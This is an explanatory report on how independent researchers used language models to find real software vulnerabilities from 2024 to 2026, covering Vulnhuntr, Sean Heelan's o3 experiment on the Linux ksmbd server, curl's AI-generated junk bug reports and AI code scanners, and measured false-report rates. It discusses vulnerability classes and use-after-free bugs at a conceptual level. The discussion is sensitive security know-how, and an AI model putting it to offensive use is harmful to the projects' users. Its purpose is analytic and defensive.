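# Real software vulnerabilities found by independent researchers with language models, 2024 to 2026

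## What a CVE shows, and what Vulnhuntr found in 2024

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something its makers never meant to allow, such as reading private files or taking control of the machine. Security researchers look for these flaws by reading code, feeding programs malformed input, and running scanners that match code against known bad patterns. Since 2024 they have also used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can read source code and describe in plain words what might be wrong with it. AI laboratories do some of this work, and independent researchers, meaning people and firms outside those laboratories, have done a good deal of it too. In the best-known case, Sean Heelan reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had found a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

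Reports of vulnerabilities found with language models usually include a CVE number. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability its own entry and number. The number can be stronger or weaker evidence that the model found a real vulnerability and that an official body checked it, depending on who issued the number and what they looked at first.

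### From suspicion to CVE

A person, a scanner or a model first flags a piece of code that may have a flaw and describes how someone could abuse it. If the flaw exists and the software's makers do not yet know about it, it is a zero-day. A careful finder then writes a proof of concept, an input or small program that shows the flaw is real by triggering it, and sends it with a report to the maintainers, the people responsible for the project. The maintainers triage the reports, deciding which are real and how serious they are, and write fixes for those they accept. At some point in this process, the flaw gets a CVE number from one of many CVE Numbering Authorities. These include software companies, open-source projects and firms that collect bug reports, and they do not all work to the same standard.

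The Linux kernel project began assigning CVE numbers for its own code in February 2024. It deliberately assigns them liberally and doesn't require anyone to demonstrate an attack. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* explains that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, because everything else on the machine depends on the kernel, and that whoever fixes a bug often cannot tell whether an attack is possible. The team normally assigns a number only after a fix has reached a supported version of the kernel, and it ties the number to that fix. Users must work out whether a given CVE matters to their systems, and the developers warn that many will not.

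The policy refers to numbering "any bugfix", but the practice is stricter. In *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned*, Lee Jones (2024), one of the three people who assign the numbers, reports 863 numbers for 16,514 changes to the kernel, about 5%. For the first release under the new system, all three read every change and voted. A change with three votes in favour got a number, and one with two got a second review. Jones looks for crashes, data leaks, buffer overflows and use-after-frees (errors in which a program uses memory after it has been released), among other things. The team does not grade severity, since a bug that nobody can reach on one device may be trivial to exploit on another. By June 2024 it had withdrawn 65 numbers after outsiders objected.

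A kernel CVE is therefore decent evidence that a bug existed and that people who know the code thought it might affect security. It doesn't show whether anyone can exploit the bug, how much of the work a model did, or how many wrong reports the model produced before the right one.

### Counting the errors

That last quantity matters most for judging a model, and researchers count it in several ways. Suppose a file contains one known flaw, and a researcher gives it to a model 50 times with the same question. In 10 runs the model reports the flaw, in 30 it reports a flaw that does not exist, and in 10 it reports nothing.

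The hit rate per run is the share of repeated runs in which the model finds the flaw, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. Each of the 30 wrong reports is a false positive. Precision is the share of delivered reports that are correct, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. The signal-to-noise ratio is the ratio of useful reports to useless ones, here 10 to 30, or 1 to 3. People disagree about which reports are useful. A maintainer may count a correct report of a trivial bug as noise, which worsens the ratio but doesn't change precision. All 10 correct reports describe the same flaw, so they count as one vulnerability.

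Now suppose the researcher reads all 40 reports, discards the wrong ones and the duplicates, and sends the maintainers a single report. The maintainers see 100% precision because a person filtered the reports, not because the model improved. A precision figure therefore means little unless readers know whether it was measured before or after that filtering.

### How Vulnhuntr works

In October 2024 Dan McInerney and Marcello Salvati released Vulnhuntr, a free tool that searches Python projects for vulnerabilities. Both worked at Protect AI, which sold security products for AI systems and so had a commercial interest in a striking result. In the abstract of their 2024 No Hat conference talk, *LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery*, they called language models' record at finding vulnerabilities "extremely mixed". The security writer Bruce Schneier thought at the time, in *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities*,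 that AI systems were not very good at it yet but were getting better.

The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, made it hard to give the model all the code and ask what was wrong with it. According to Compass Security's *xvulnhuntr* (2025), even a small codebase could fill Claude's entire window of 200,000 tokens (word fragments). McInerney also says in Help Net Security's *Vulnhuntr* that the more irrelevant code the model receives, the more likely it is to miss real flaws or invent false ones.

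Vulnhuntr is a harness, the software around a model that feeds it code, runs its tools and collects its results. The model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the journalist Akshaya Asokan reported at the launch in *Researchers Debut AI Tool That Helps Detect Zero-Days* (2024). The README of Protect AI's *Vulnhuntr* describes the procedure. The model first summarises the target project's own description, so that later prompts can include some context about what the software is for. The tool picks out files that handle input from remote users, such as the data in a web request. The model reads one of these files whole and lists anything suspicious, and for each suspicion the tool sends a second prompt specific to that type of flaw.

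At this point the model usually lacks some of the code it needs, because the file passes the user's input to a function defined elsewhere, and whether the input is dangerous depends on what that function does with it. The model names the function, class or variable it needs, the tool adds the definition to the prompt, and the model analyzes the code again. The tool finds definitions with Jedi, a Python library made for autocompletion in code editors. This repeats until the model has the full chain of calls from the user's input to the operation that might do harm. The model then writes a report with its reasoning, a proof of concept and a confidence score out of 10.

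Accounts differ on whether Protect AI also trained the model for this task. Asokan writes that the researchers fine-tuned it on code from before and after security patches. Dave Aitel, a veteran of the field, summarized their talk in *Hacking the Edges of Knowledge* (2024). By his account, they advised against relying on fine-tuning, because training on vulnerability data can make a model oversensitive and produce many false positives. Aitel's account fits the released tool better, since users connect it to the ordinary commercial Claude or GPT using their own access.

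### What it found

McInerney and Salvati said they had found more than a dozen zero-days in popular Python projects, according to Dark Reading's *Open Source LLM Tool Sniffs Out Python Zero-Days* (2024). Vulnhuntr's README lists ten of them, in eight projects, as a sample. The tool looks for seven classes of flaw, and the listed vulnerabilities cover six.

| Class of flaw | What an attacker can do | Projects on the list |
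|---|---|---|
| Remote code execution | Run commands on the server | Langflow, Ragflow |
| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in another user's browser | ComfyUI, gpt_academic |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server send requests to addresses of the attacker's choice | FastChat, LLaVA |
| Arbitrary file overwrite | Replace files on the server | gpt-researcher, Letta |
| Local file inclusion | Read files on the server | gpt_academic |
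| Insecure direct object reference | Reach other users' data by changing an identifier | Langflow |
| SQL injection | Slip commands into a database query | None |

All eight are tools for building or running AI models, the kind of software Protect AI specialised in. They were also popular, with 14,000 to 67,000 stars (users' bookmarks) each on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to a later count in the README.

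Protect AI published the full report that Vulnhuntr's model generated for one of its finds, a flaw in Ragflow. Ragflow let a logged-in user add a language model by sending its details to the server. The code took the supplier's name from the request, used it as a key to look up an entry in a Python dictionary (a table of keys and values), and created an object from whatever class it found there. Vulnhuntr's model classified the flaw as critical remote code execution, with a confidence score of 8. Its proof of concept was a request in which the supplier's name was a snippet of Python that would import the operating-system module and run a command.

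By the report's own description of the code, that request should fail. When a program uses a string as a dictionary key, Python looks up the string without executing it, and raises an error if the key is missing. An attacker could choose only among the classes that Ragflow's developers had put in the dictionary. The printed proof of concept therefore does not prove the flaw. One of those classes might still do something dangerous with the attacker's other parameters, and someone at Protect AI may have built a working exploit before filing the report.

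It still got a CVE number, CVE-2024-10131. MITRE's *Remote Code Execution in infiniflow/ragflow* (2024), the official record, lists the assigner as huntr, which reserved the number on 18 October 2024 and published the entry the next day. Huntr is a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reports of flaws, and it belonged to Protect AI, so the finder's own firm issued the number. The catalogue's description, which INCIBE's *CVE-2024-10131* (2024) reproduces, follows the model's report almost word for word, including the claim that a malicious key leads to code execution. The published severity scores differ. OpenCVE's *Remote Code Execution in infiniflow/ragflow* (2024) shows 9.8 out of 10, on the assumption that the attacker needs no login, although the model's report had noted that a login was necessary. INCIBE shows 8.8, the standard formula's result for an attacker with an ordinary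 account.

The fix, which Dark Reading reported within days, is better evidence that something was wrong with Ragflow. Ragflow's developers had no stake in Protect AI's tool. Still, a developer may tighten a check because it is easy, without establishing that the attack works.

### What nobody counted

Vulnhuntr's precision and signal-to-noise ratio can't be calculated from "more than a dozen" finds, because neither the README nor the press accounts give the number of projects McInerney and Salvati scanned, the number of reports the model wrote, or the number they read and discarded before submitting the good ones. The README's claim that these were the first zero-days an AI discovered autonomously is also weak. People chose the projects, and Protect AI recommends that users pick out the files that handle remote input and scan them one at a time. Whether the finds were the first is doubtful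 too, since ZeroPath, a rival firm quoted by Schneier, dated its own AI-assisted finds from July 2024.

The researchers said that the tool produced fewer false positives than other code scanners, again without giving a figure. They offered the tool's confidence score instead of a measured error rate. A score below 7 means a flaw is unlikely, a 7 deserves investigation, and an 8 or higher means the report is very likely valid. These are the researchers' own rules of thumb, and a model's stated confidence can be badly off. They also told Asokan that repeated runs on the same project can give different results, so a single run can miss flaws, though how often is unknown.

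Vulnhuntr's developers also acknowledged that the tool analyzed only Python code. Compass Security extended it to C#, Java and Go in 2025, but released the new version without testing its accuracy.

*Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (Wang, Xu and Asokan, August 2026) reports an outside test of Vulnhuntr, run at the University of Waterloo on Python projects with 80 known flaws. The test used a flawed version and a fixed version of the code for each flaw, and a good tool should flag only the flawed one. Vulnhuntr's recall, the share of the known flaws that it found, was 45%, and its precision was 52%. Since half the versions were flawed, that precision is barely better than random guessing would give. Bandit, a conventional scanner that matches fixed patterns, had a recall of 84% and a precision of 75%. The precision figures are probably too high for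 every tool, because the team checked whether each warning concerned the known flaw and seems to have left unrelated warnings out of the count.

Vulnhuntr compared better with conventional scanners on nine more recent CVEs. It found four, while Bandit found three and CodeQL found two, and judging from its figures, it raised two false alarms. In one mistake, it reported a flaw in a function that did not exist, with a confidence of 9 out of 10. In another, the model picked out two functions, one of them vulnerable, but then examined only the harmless one and cleared both.

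There are two reasons not to judge the 2024 tool by these numbers. Wang and colleagues built a competing scanner, which performed best. More importantly, they seem to have run Vulnhuntr on Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, since they hosted the model themselves and estimated its costs on that basis. Protect AI recommended Claude and had warned that open models failed to format their answers as the tool required. The Waterloo team had to patch the tool to handle this problem. Stronger models may well do better in a similar role. In *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark of code scanners, every general-purpose language model beat three widely used rule-based scanners, though the score gives far more weight to missed flaws than to false alarms. The error rate of Vulnhuntr with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the combination that produced the 2024 finds, remains unknown.

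## May 2025: Sean Heelan's experiment with o3 on the Linux kernel

Sean Heelan, an independent vulnerability researcher, published the kind of counts that are missing for Vulnhuntr. In early 2025 he was auditing part of the Linux kernel by hand, as a break from building tools around language models. When OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, he tried it on bugs he had already found. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes how o3 found one of those bugs in a few of its runs, and how he then noticed that it had also reported a bug he didn't know about.

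### ksmbd and use-after-free

Heelan was auditing ksmbd, a file server inside the Linux kernel that lets other computers open and save files over a network using SMB, the file-sharing protocol that Windows uses. According to the kernel documentation's *KSMBD*, the server does the speed-critical work in the kernel and leaves other jobs, such as managing user accounts, to a program outside it. A bug in ksmbd can be serious because it handles network messages inside the kernel. However, few machines probably run it. The documentation labels it experimental, and Hrvoje Mišetić, who examined it for the security firm Sysdig, wrote that most Linux distributions do not include it or turn it on by default.

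Both bugs in Heelan's account are use-after-frees. A C program allocates a block of memory, stores data there and keeps a pointer, which is the block's address. When the program no longer needs the data, it frees the block, and another part of the program can then reuse that memory. The pointer still holds the old address, so if the program uses it again, it reads or overwrites whatever is there now. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37899*, the program may then crash, leak data or, in the worst case, run an attacker's code. These bugs are easy to miss because the line that frees the memory and the line that uses it can be far apart, and each can look correct by itself.

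Heelan tested o3 on CVE-2025-37778, a vulnerability he had found by hand. In ksmbd, a logged-in client's session holds a pointer to a record of the user. If the client logs in again through Kerberos, a login system common in company networks, ksmbd frees the old record and calls a function that should supply a new one. That function can return without supplying one, and other code then uses the freed record. Heelan wrote a patch for ksmbd on 7 April 2025.

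To find this bug, a reader has to work out how the session gets into the state in which ksmbd frees the record, see that the next function may not replace it, and realise that other code can still use it. Heelan thought this was a fair test, neither trivial nor extremely complicated. He estimated that he could explain the bug to a colleague in ten minutes and that the functions between an incoming message and the bug came to about 3,300 lines of code.

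### One query, 100 times

Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code. He started with the function that handles the "session setup" command and followed its function calls three levels deep, including every function he reached. He also included the code that receives requests and closes connections, because otherwise the model would have to guess how the data structures were set up. He wanted to know how o3 would perform inside an automated bug-finding tool, which could apply the same procedure to every command. But he chose three levels because this bug needed three, and a tool searching for unknown bugs wouldn't know how many to include.

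The prompt included a short description of ksmbd and the attacks it might face. Heelan told the model in *system_prompt_uafs.prompt* to look for use-after-frees, trace the path to each suspected bug, and check how an attacker could satisfy every condition along the way. He told it to ask for any important definitions that were missing instead of guessing, and that reporting nothing was better than reporting a false positive. Heelan compared writing the prompt to saying a prayer, and had not tested whether any of this helped.

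The model had no tools or agent software, so it could not run ksmbd, open another file or test its answer. Heelan's harness only sent the query 100 times and saved the answers. The repeats matter because a model's answers vary from run to run.

o3 found the known bug in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. Heelan counted the remaining 28 reports as false positives. These numbers add up to 102, which he does not explain. Perhaps two runs produced more than one report. Taken as they stand, they give a precision of 8 out of 36, or 22%, before any human filtering. The prompt had assured the model that its checks would mean it never reported a false positive, and more than three quarters of its reports were false positives anyway.

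Heelan also ran the same test on two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the bug in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind Vulnhuntr's finds, found it in none. Heelan describes o3 as two to three times better than 3.7 Sonnet, but the difference between o3's 8 finds and 3.7 Sonnet's 3 could be chance. A standard test for the difference between two proportions gives a z of about 1.55, below the 1.96 that researchers usually require. The difference between o3 and 3.5 Sonnet is less likely to be chance (z is about 2.9). Both comparisons cover only one bug and one prompt, and Heelan didn't claim to have found the best prompt for any of the models.

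### The second bug

Heelan then made the task harder by giving o3 the code for all of ksmbd's commands, rather than just one, along with the code that sets up and closes connections. This came to about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens, and he again ran the query 100 times. If the model could handle whole files, a tool built around it could be much simpler.

o3 found the known bug only once. While reading the output of the other runs, Heelan came across a report of a similar bug in the code that handles logging off. This became CVE-2025-37899.

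The new bug depends on two connections sharing one session, which newer versions of SMB allow. ksmbd can handle requests from both at the same time. If the client logs off on one connection while ksmbd is still handling a request on the other, the logoff code waits only for requests on its own connection to finish before it frees the user record. The request still running on the other connection may then use the freed record. ksmbd counts the requests using a session so that it doesn't free the session too early, but it keeps no such count for the user record inside it.

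The memory is freed in one thread and used in another (threads are sequences of instructions that run side by side). No single path through the code contains the free followed by the use, so finding the bug takes more than following one path. Heelan wrote that, as far as he knew, this was the first public description of a language model finding a bug of this kind.

Heelan also learned from the report that his own fix for the Kerberos bug was inadequate. He had proposed setting the pointer to null, an empty value, immediately after freeing the record. The logoff code already did this and was still vulnerable, because another thread could use the pointer between the two steps. Nothing in the Kerberos code prevented the same thing. Heelan had used shared sessions to reach an earlier ksmbd bug, but hadn't thought of them when he wrote this fix.

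Heelan went back to o3's reports on the Kerberos bug. Some contained the same mistake as his own fix, but others included a warning that setting the pointer to null would not be enough. He concluded that, in theory, he would have written a better fix with o3's help. He said "in theory" because there were so many false reports that he might not have read the good ones closely enough to notice the warning.

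Heelan's patch to *ksmbd* (2025) fixes the logoff bug by removing the four lines that freed the user record at logoff. The kernel developer Namjae Jeon approved it, and Steve French committed it on 25 April, almost a month before the blog post. The CVE entry followed on 20 May, according to *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025) in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Users of version 6.6, an older kernel that developers still support, had to wait longer for the fix. Nazar Kalashnikov was still submitting it for that version in November 2025.

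### What "about 1:50" could mean

Heelan puts the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1:50 "in this case" but does not show how he counted. He is presumably describing the test with 12,000 lines, because the first test produced 8 correct reports and 28 false ones, a ratio of 1:3.5.

Heelan may have counted runs. o3 reported the known bug once, and he mentions one report of the new bug, which would make two useful reports in 100 runs. Many of the other runs may have reported nothing, and reading those would take very little time. He may instead have meant 50 false reports for each correct one, which would be far more work to check. According to a post on the Telegram channel linkersec, recorded by CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer security response centre, the ratio means that o3 found the new bug in about 1 run out of 50. It isn't clear from Heelan's blog post which interpretation is right,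 so it isn't safe to treat 1:50 as a precision of 2%.

### The arithmetic of repeated runs

A model that finds a bug in 8% of runs can still be useful if someone runs it enough times. If each run independently has a probability *p* of finding the bug, the probability that all *n* runs miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Test | Hit rate per run | Runs needed for a 90% chance of a hit | Chance of a hit in 100 runs |
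|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 3,300 lines | 8% | 28 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3,300 lines | 3% | 76 | 95% |
| o3, 12,000 lines | 1% | 230 | 63% |

On the smaller piece of code, 28 runs of o3 would also produce about 8 false reports, which an expert could read in a reasonable time. On the larger one, 100 runs would miss a bug that o3 finds in 1% of runs more than a third of the time, and ten runs would have only about a 10% chance of finding it. Heelan doesn't say how many false reports the larger test produced, so the number to expect from 230 runs is unknown.

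These estimates are rough. Eight hits in 100 runs are compatible with a true hit rate of about 4% to 15%, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 15 to 55, rather than 28. A single hit in 100 is compatible with a rate of about 0.2% to 5%, so the number needed could be anywhere from 40 to more than 1,000. The hit rate also differs from bug to bug, and there may be some bugs a model can't find however many times it is run. The formula also leaves out the chance that a person overlooks the model's correct report.

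### Who did what

| Heelan | o3 |
|---|---|
| Chose ksmbd, where he had already found bugs | Read the code it was given |
| Chose which code to include and described how ksmbd works | Connected the logoff code with requests on a second connection |
| Told the model to look for use-after-frees | Described the sequence of events that leads to the bug |
| Ran the query 100 times on each piece of code | Suggested what an attacker might achieve |
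| Read the output and recognised the correct report | In some reports on the Kerberos bug, noticed that the obvious fix was insufficient |
| Wrote the patch that the kernel developers accepted | |

o3's contribution was large. It supplied the central idea, that another connection might still be using the record, and Heelan hadn't seen this bug in a server he was already auditing. But he had narrowed the search considerably before the model read a line, and without him the correct report would have stayed among the false ones.

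### Objections and replies

Heelan did not build a proof of concept. On Hacker News, one commenter objected that code outside the model's view might prevent the bug, and that reports from language models need stricter validation than others. Heelan replied that the bug was real. The kernel developers, who know the surrounding code, accepted his patch, which supports his claim. The CVE number adds little further evidence, since the kernel project doesn't ask for a proof of concept. It's reasonable to believe the bug existed, though a working demonstration would have been stronger evidence than the agreement of several experts.

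Other critics focused on the help that the model received. Heelan had selected code that he knew contained a bug, and told o3 which type of bug to look for. A commenter on his blog added that finding the new bug was no surprise because it closely resembled the old one. Both bugs do involve freeing the same user record. The 12,000-line test partly answers the first complaint, since Heelan did not know about the logoff bug when he put that code together. But o3 still had the hint in the prompt, and the test reveals little about how it would perform on a whole kernel without one. Heelan claimed that o3 had a "reasonable chance" of solving, or helping to solve, a problem that fits in under 10,000 lines. That seems optimistic unless the user runs it many times, since o3 found the known bug in only one of 100 runs at 12,000 lines.

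The researcher known as noperator built Slice, a tool that combines conventional code analysis with a language model to pick out the relevant code, and tested it on CVE-2025-37778. In a later talk, *on the money*, noperator reported that Slice could "very reliably" find the bug again, in a couple of minutes and for about three dollars a run. This suggests that software can do some of the selection that a person would otherwise do by hand. But noperator already knew which bug the tool had to find, so this is weaker evidence than a new discovery would be.

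The need for an expert is the most serious limitation, because it affects how much work every find takes. Heelan knew ksmbd well enough to tell a real bug from a plausible but false report. In the Hacker News thread *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday in the Linux SMB*, one commenter also pointed out the need for this expertise and argued that the real gains would come from automating the sorting of real bugs from false ones. Another thought 1:50 was a great ratio for finding a needle in a haystack. That depends on how long the reports take to read, and Heelan does not say how many hours he spent reading them, so there is no way to tell whether he would have found the bug sooner by reading the code himself.

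Heelan told a critic on his blog that a model could produce "99% nonsense" and still be useful if something could reliably check its reports. He compared this to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of malformed inputs, nearly all of which find nothing. A commenter in the Hacker News thread explained that memory errors suit this approach. The kernel has a detector called KASAN that raises an alarm when code touches freed memory, so an agent could keep sending inputs to an unmodified ksmbd until the alarm goes off. Heelan's experiment had no such check, so he filtered the reports himself.

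The new bug may also be of little use to an attacker. Heelan wrote on Hacker News that it was probably hard to exploit because the timing has to be very precise, though he had not tried. He added that ksmbd had better bugs to exploit. The official severity scores vary widely. Red Hat's page gives the bug 4.7 out of 10, assuming that an attack is complex and can only crash the machine. The same page lists scores of 7.8 from NVD and 8.8 from the CVE programme's site, both based on the assumption that an attack is simple. Red Hat's assumption about complexity fits Heelan's description better, but Red Hat also assumes that the attacker already has local access, which is odd for a network server. The bug Heelan found by hand looks more dangerous. MITRE's *CVE-2025-37778* (2025) shows a score of 9.8 for it, partly because an attack does not depend on timing.

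Heelan considered this a "luxury problem" when the question is whether models can find bugs at all. That is fair, but finding the bug doesn't show that o3 could break into a Linux machine. In 2026, he separately tested whether models could write working attacks.

Heelan also promised a post on how o3 performed across all the bugs he had found in ksmbd, which would have shown whether 8% was typical. By August 2026 the post does not seem to have appeared on his blog, so the published hit rates still come from a single known bug.

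## June 2025 to January 2026: false reports, and who did the checking

Heelan read o3's false reports himself, including the 28 from his smaller test, so the kernel developers didn't have to. Other people sent a model's output straight to the maintainers, who had to sort the real bugs from the invented ones. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, have described this in unusual detail. Daniel Stenberg, who created and leads curl, estimates that up to 30 billion installations are in use, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), a report on one of his talks.

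### Bugs that did not exist

In 2019 curl began paying outsiders for reports of vulnerabilities, with rewards ranging from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. They submitted the reports through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that the programme had uncovered 81 real vulnerabilities and paid more than $90,000.

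Language models made it easy to write a convincing report without finding anything. In May 2025 someone claimed to have found a new attack on curl's code for HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol. The report included a proof of concept, a description of the test setup and output from GDB, a debugger for inspecting a program as it runs. A debugger session is normally good evidence for a bug, so including one made the report harder to dismiss. But the session was fake, and the function described in the report did not exist in curl. Stenberg told his audience he had wasted far too much time on it.

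Three or four of the security team's seven members looked at each report, usually for half an hour each but sometimes for up to three hours, so a report took between 1.5 and 12 person-hours. The team received about two reports a week in the first half of 2025, and Stenberg mentions eight bad ones in one week in July. Some of his colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl, and one bad report could take up all that time.

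By early July, about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. At that rate, the team had to check about 20 reports to find one, which would take 30 to 240 person-hours. The true figure is probably nearer the low end, since few reports took three hours.

The 5% covers all reports, so it does not measure the precision of language models. Stenberg classed only about 20% of the reports as "AI slop", his term for worthless AI-written reports. Many of the others were also bad, and he often suspected that a model was involved but could not tell. He later estimated that one report in six used to be real, compared with one in 20 or 30 by early 2026. Language models probably caused much of that decline, but the figures do not show how much was due to them and how much to careless people.

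### The end of the bounty

Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four admitted they had, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. He also considered charging a fee for each report, but thought that too hostile for an open project, and in the end he stopped paying for reports.

Stenberg's announcement of 26 January 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, gives 31 January as the official end of the bounty, but his later post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) gives 1 February. The simplest explanation is that 31 January was the last day with a bounty and 1 February the first day without one.

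He wasn't sure it would work, because many reporters seemed to believe they were helping. On 4 February he wrote that early data showed little difference. By his later account, however, junk reports stopped being a problem in March, when the project returned to HackerOne without a bounty.

### How Joshua Rogers used AI scanners

While curl was receiving these reports, Joshua Rogers, a security engineer, was using free trials of commercial code scanners built around language models. His employer was thinking of buying one. Rogers's *Hacking with AI SASTs*, from September 2025, compares five of these scanners. SAST, or static application security testing, means looking for flaws in code without running it. Rogers says no vendor paid him or knew he would write about its product.

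Rogers could not see inside the scanners, so his description of how they work is partly guesswork. He divides the process into three steps:

1. **Preparing the code.** The scanner breaks the source code into a tree of functions and statements and builds an index, so that a model can look things up. Some scanners also try to work out what the program is for. Squid, for example, is a proxy, a program that fetches web pages on behalf of its users, so a report that Squid can be made to fetch outside addresses is useless. Rogers received one anyway.
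2. **Looking for suspicious code.** Some scanners first run conventional tools with very loose rules, which flag many harmless places along with the dangerous ones. ZeroPath, the product he liked best, also seems to question the model about one function at a time. The model then follows the calls from each suspicious place, as in Vulnhuntr.
3. **Filtering the results.** The scanner discards reports about code that an attacker cannot reach or that other code protects, merges duplicates and rates the severity of what remains.

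The last step worked unevenly. Rogers put Corgea's false positive rate at about 50%, and nearly all of Amplify's reports were false. ZeroPath's error rate varied by project. It often misread macros, which are shorthand definitions in C code, and it also reported the same bug several times. Rogers ignored the severity ratings because he found them too unreliable.

Results varied between scans, so Rogers scanned each project at least twice, then again with an instruction to report every serious bug, including any place where the code did not do what its programmer seemed to intend.

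At first he checked the results himself and sent fixes to the projects. When he couldn't understand a report, he gave it to ChatGPT with the source code and asked whether the bug was real, and sometimes asked for a proof of concept. He told the podcast host Josh Bressers that after he sent curl about 15 reports, Stenberg asked where they were coming from. Stenberg then asked for all of the scanner's results, because he knew the code and could check them faster. From then on the maintainers did most of the checking, as they had with the bounty reports, but this time they had volunteered.

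### Counting the fixes

The number of fixes grew quickly. Stenberg's first post on Rogers's list, which Willison quotes in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, mentions 22. Willison searched curl's public records and found 49 completed changes. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg counts about 50 fixes from the first list, which had more than 200 entries. Rogers then sent two more lists, with 47 and 158 entries. In *Retrospective*, he counts around 150 fixes in total and says that about 98% of the bugs came from ZeroPath. ZeroPath (2025) claimed nearly 170 fixes on 21 October. As the vendor, it had an interest in a high number, but its figure is consistent with the earlier ones.

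Fifty of the 200 entries led to fixes. Stenberg wrote that the rest included some false positives and many minor issues that the team disagreed with or didn't think worth fixing. Rogers reports that Stenberg put ZeroPath's false positives at around 20%. If that rate applies to the first list, about 40 entries were wrong and roughly 110 were arguable or too minor to matter. The list's precision could then be from 25% to 80%, depending on how many of those 110 count as correct.

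Most of the fixes were for ordinary bugs, such as mixed-up variables and small memory leaks, and one corrected a comment that misdescribed a function. A few of the bugs had security implications. For example, curl's code for TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol, did not check that each packet came from the server it had first contacted, so an attacker on the same network could insert false data. Stenberg called the tools an "evolutionary step" and pointed out that curl normally fixes several hundred bugs per release.

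The curl team already ran several conventional scanners and fixed everything they reported. Stenberg thinks ZeroPath found more mainly because it could read all of the code. The older scanners need a built version of the program, and curl has too many possible configurations to build them all.

### A correct finding without a CVE

Rogers's first report to curl was about krb5-ftp, the code that let curl log in to file servers using Kerberos. According to Stenberg's *Bye bye Kerberos FTP* (2025), the report of 16 September correctly identified a possible buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. A malicious server might have used it to attack curl.

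The report also identified a second bug, which Stenberg had introduced in the same code change. It stopped krb5-ftp from working at all, so nobody could reach the overflow. Stenberg told curl's mailing list in *drop support for Kerberos5 FTP* (2025) that the feature had been broken since May 2024 and no user had complained. The team removed the feature.

The bug received no CVE because it gave attackers no way to attack a user. The curl project assigns its own CVE numbers, and Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes a stricter process than the Linux kernel's. The curl team works out with the reporter what triggers the flaw and what it can lead to. A count of CVEs would therefore miss this bug, although the scanner's analysis of the code was correct, along with nearly all of the other bugs from Rogers's lists.

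Stenberg had written in May 2025 that curl had not received a single valid security report made with AI help. Google's Big Sleep project sent the first in August, and it became CVE-2025-9086. Rogers's lists, which Stenberg said contained "truly awesome findings", came next, along with a confirmed vulnerability from Stanislav Fort of the security firm Aisle. Stenberg only partly changed his mind. Willison quotes him suggesting in January 2024 that even a small human check would make such tools much more useful, and he kept complaining about junk reports after praising Rogers.

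### A test on 24 projects

Rogers and ZeroPath each describe a case that went well. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, chose their targets first and reported all the results. In the January version of the study, they ran five research tools that use language models and two conventional scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, on 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, including sections of the Linux kernel, the text editor Vim and the automation server Jenkins.

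The tools produced thousands of reports, so the researchers took up to ten per tool from each project. Two of them judged each report separately and then discussed any disagreements. They checked 385 reports in more than 150 hours, or at least 23 minutes per report. The false discovery rate is the share of checked reports that were wrong, the opposite of precision. Adding up their counts gives these totals:

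| Tool | Language model | Reports checked | False | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67 | 65 | 97% |
| KNighter | o3-mini | 29 | 29 | 100% |
| IRIS | GPT-4 | 107 | 101 | 94% |
| LLMDFA | GPT-4 | 15 | 14 | 93% |
| INFERROI | GPT-4 | 30 | 28 | 93% |
| CodeQL | None | 87 | 77 | 89% |
| Semgrep | None | 50 | 49 | 98% |

CodeQL's 85% on C and C++ was the best result for one group of languages. Errors most often occurred because a tool did not follow data far enough through the program. Some mistakes were cruder, such as when a model mistook an ordinary variable named "new" in a Linux sound driver for a C++ instruction that allocates memory.

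These rates are much worse than the 20% that Rogers reports for ZeroPath on curl, partly because the two figures measure different things. Li and colleagues counted a report as correct only if it described a real vulnerability of the type the tool was looking for, whereas the curl team welcomed reports of ordinary bugs too. The research tools also used older models.

A later version of the study suggests that the way a tool uses its model matters too. The researchers added two general coding agents, which can search a project on their own. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, made 44 reports, 9 of them false (20%). Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, made 131, 103 of them false (79%). Putting GPT-5.4 into the older tools helped less. IRIS's false-report rate fell to 79%, but INFERROI's was still 96%.

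### What checking costs

The curl scans needed human experts to check the results, but not to choose which parts of the code to scan. Heelan had picked out 3,300 lines for o3, but Rogers gave the scanner all of curl, about 180,000 lines, and most of the fixes came from results he had not filtered. Stenberg said that a clever human has to decide whether a finding is real and important, and curl's maintainers knew the code better than anyone. Willison also credits experienced professionals for these finds.

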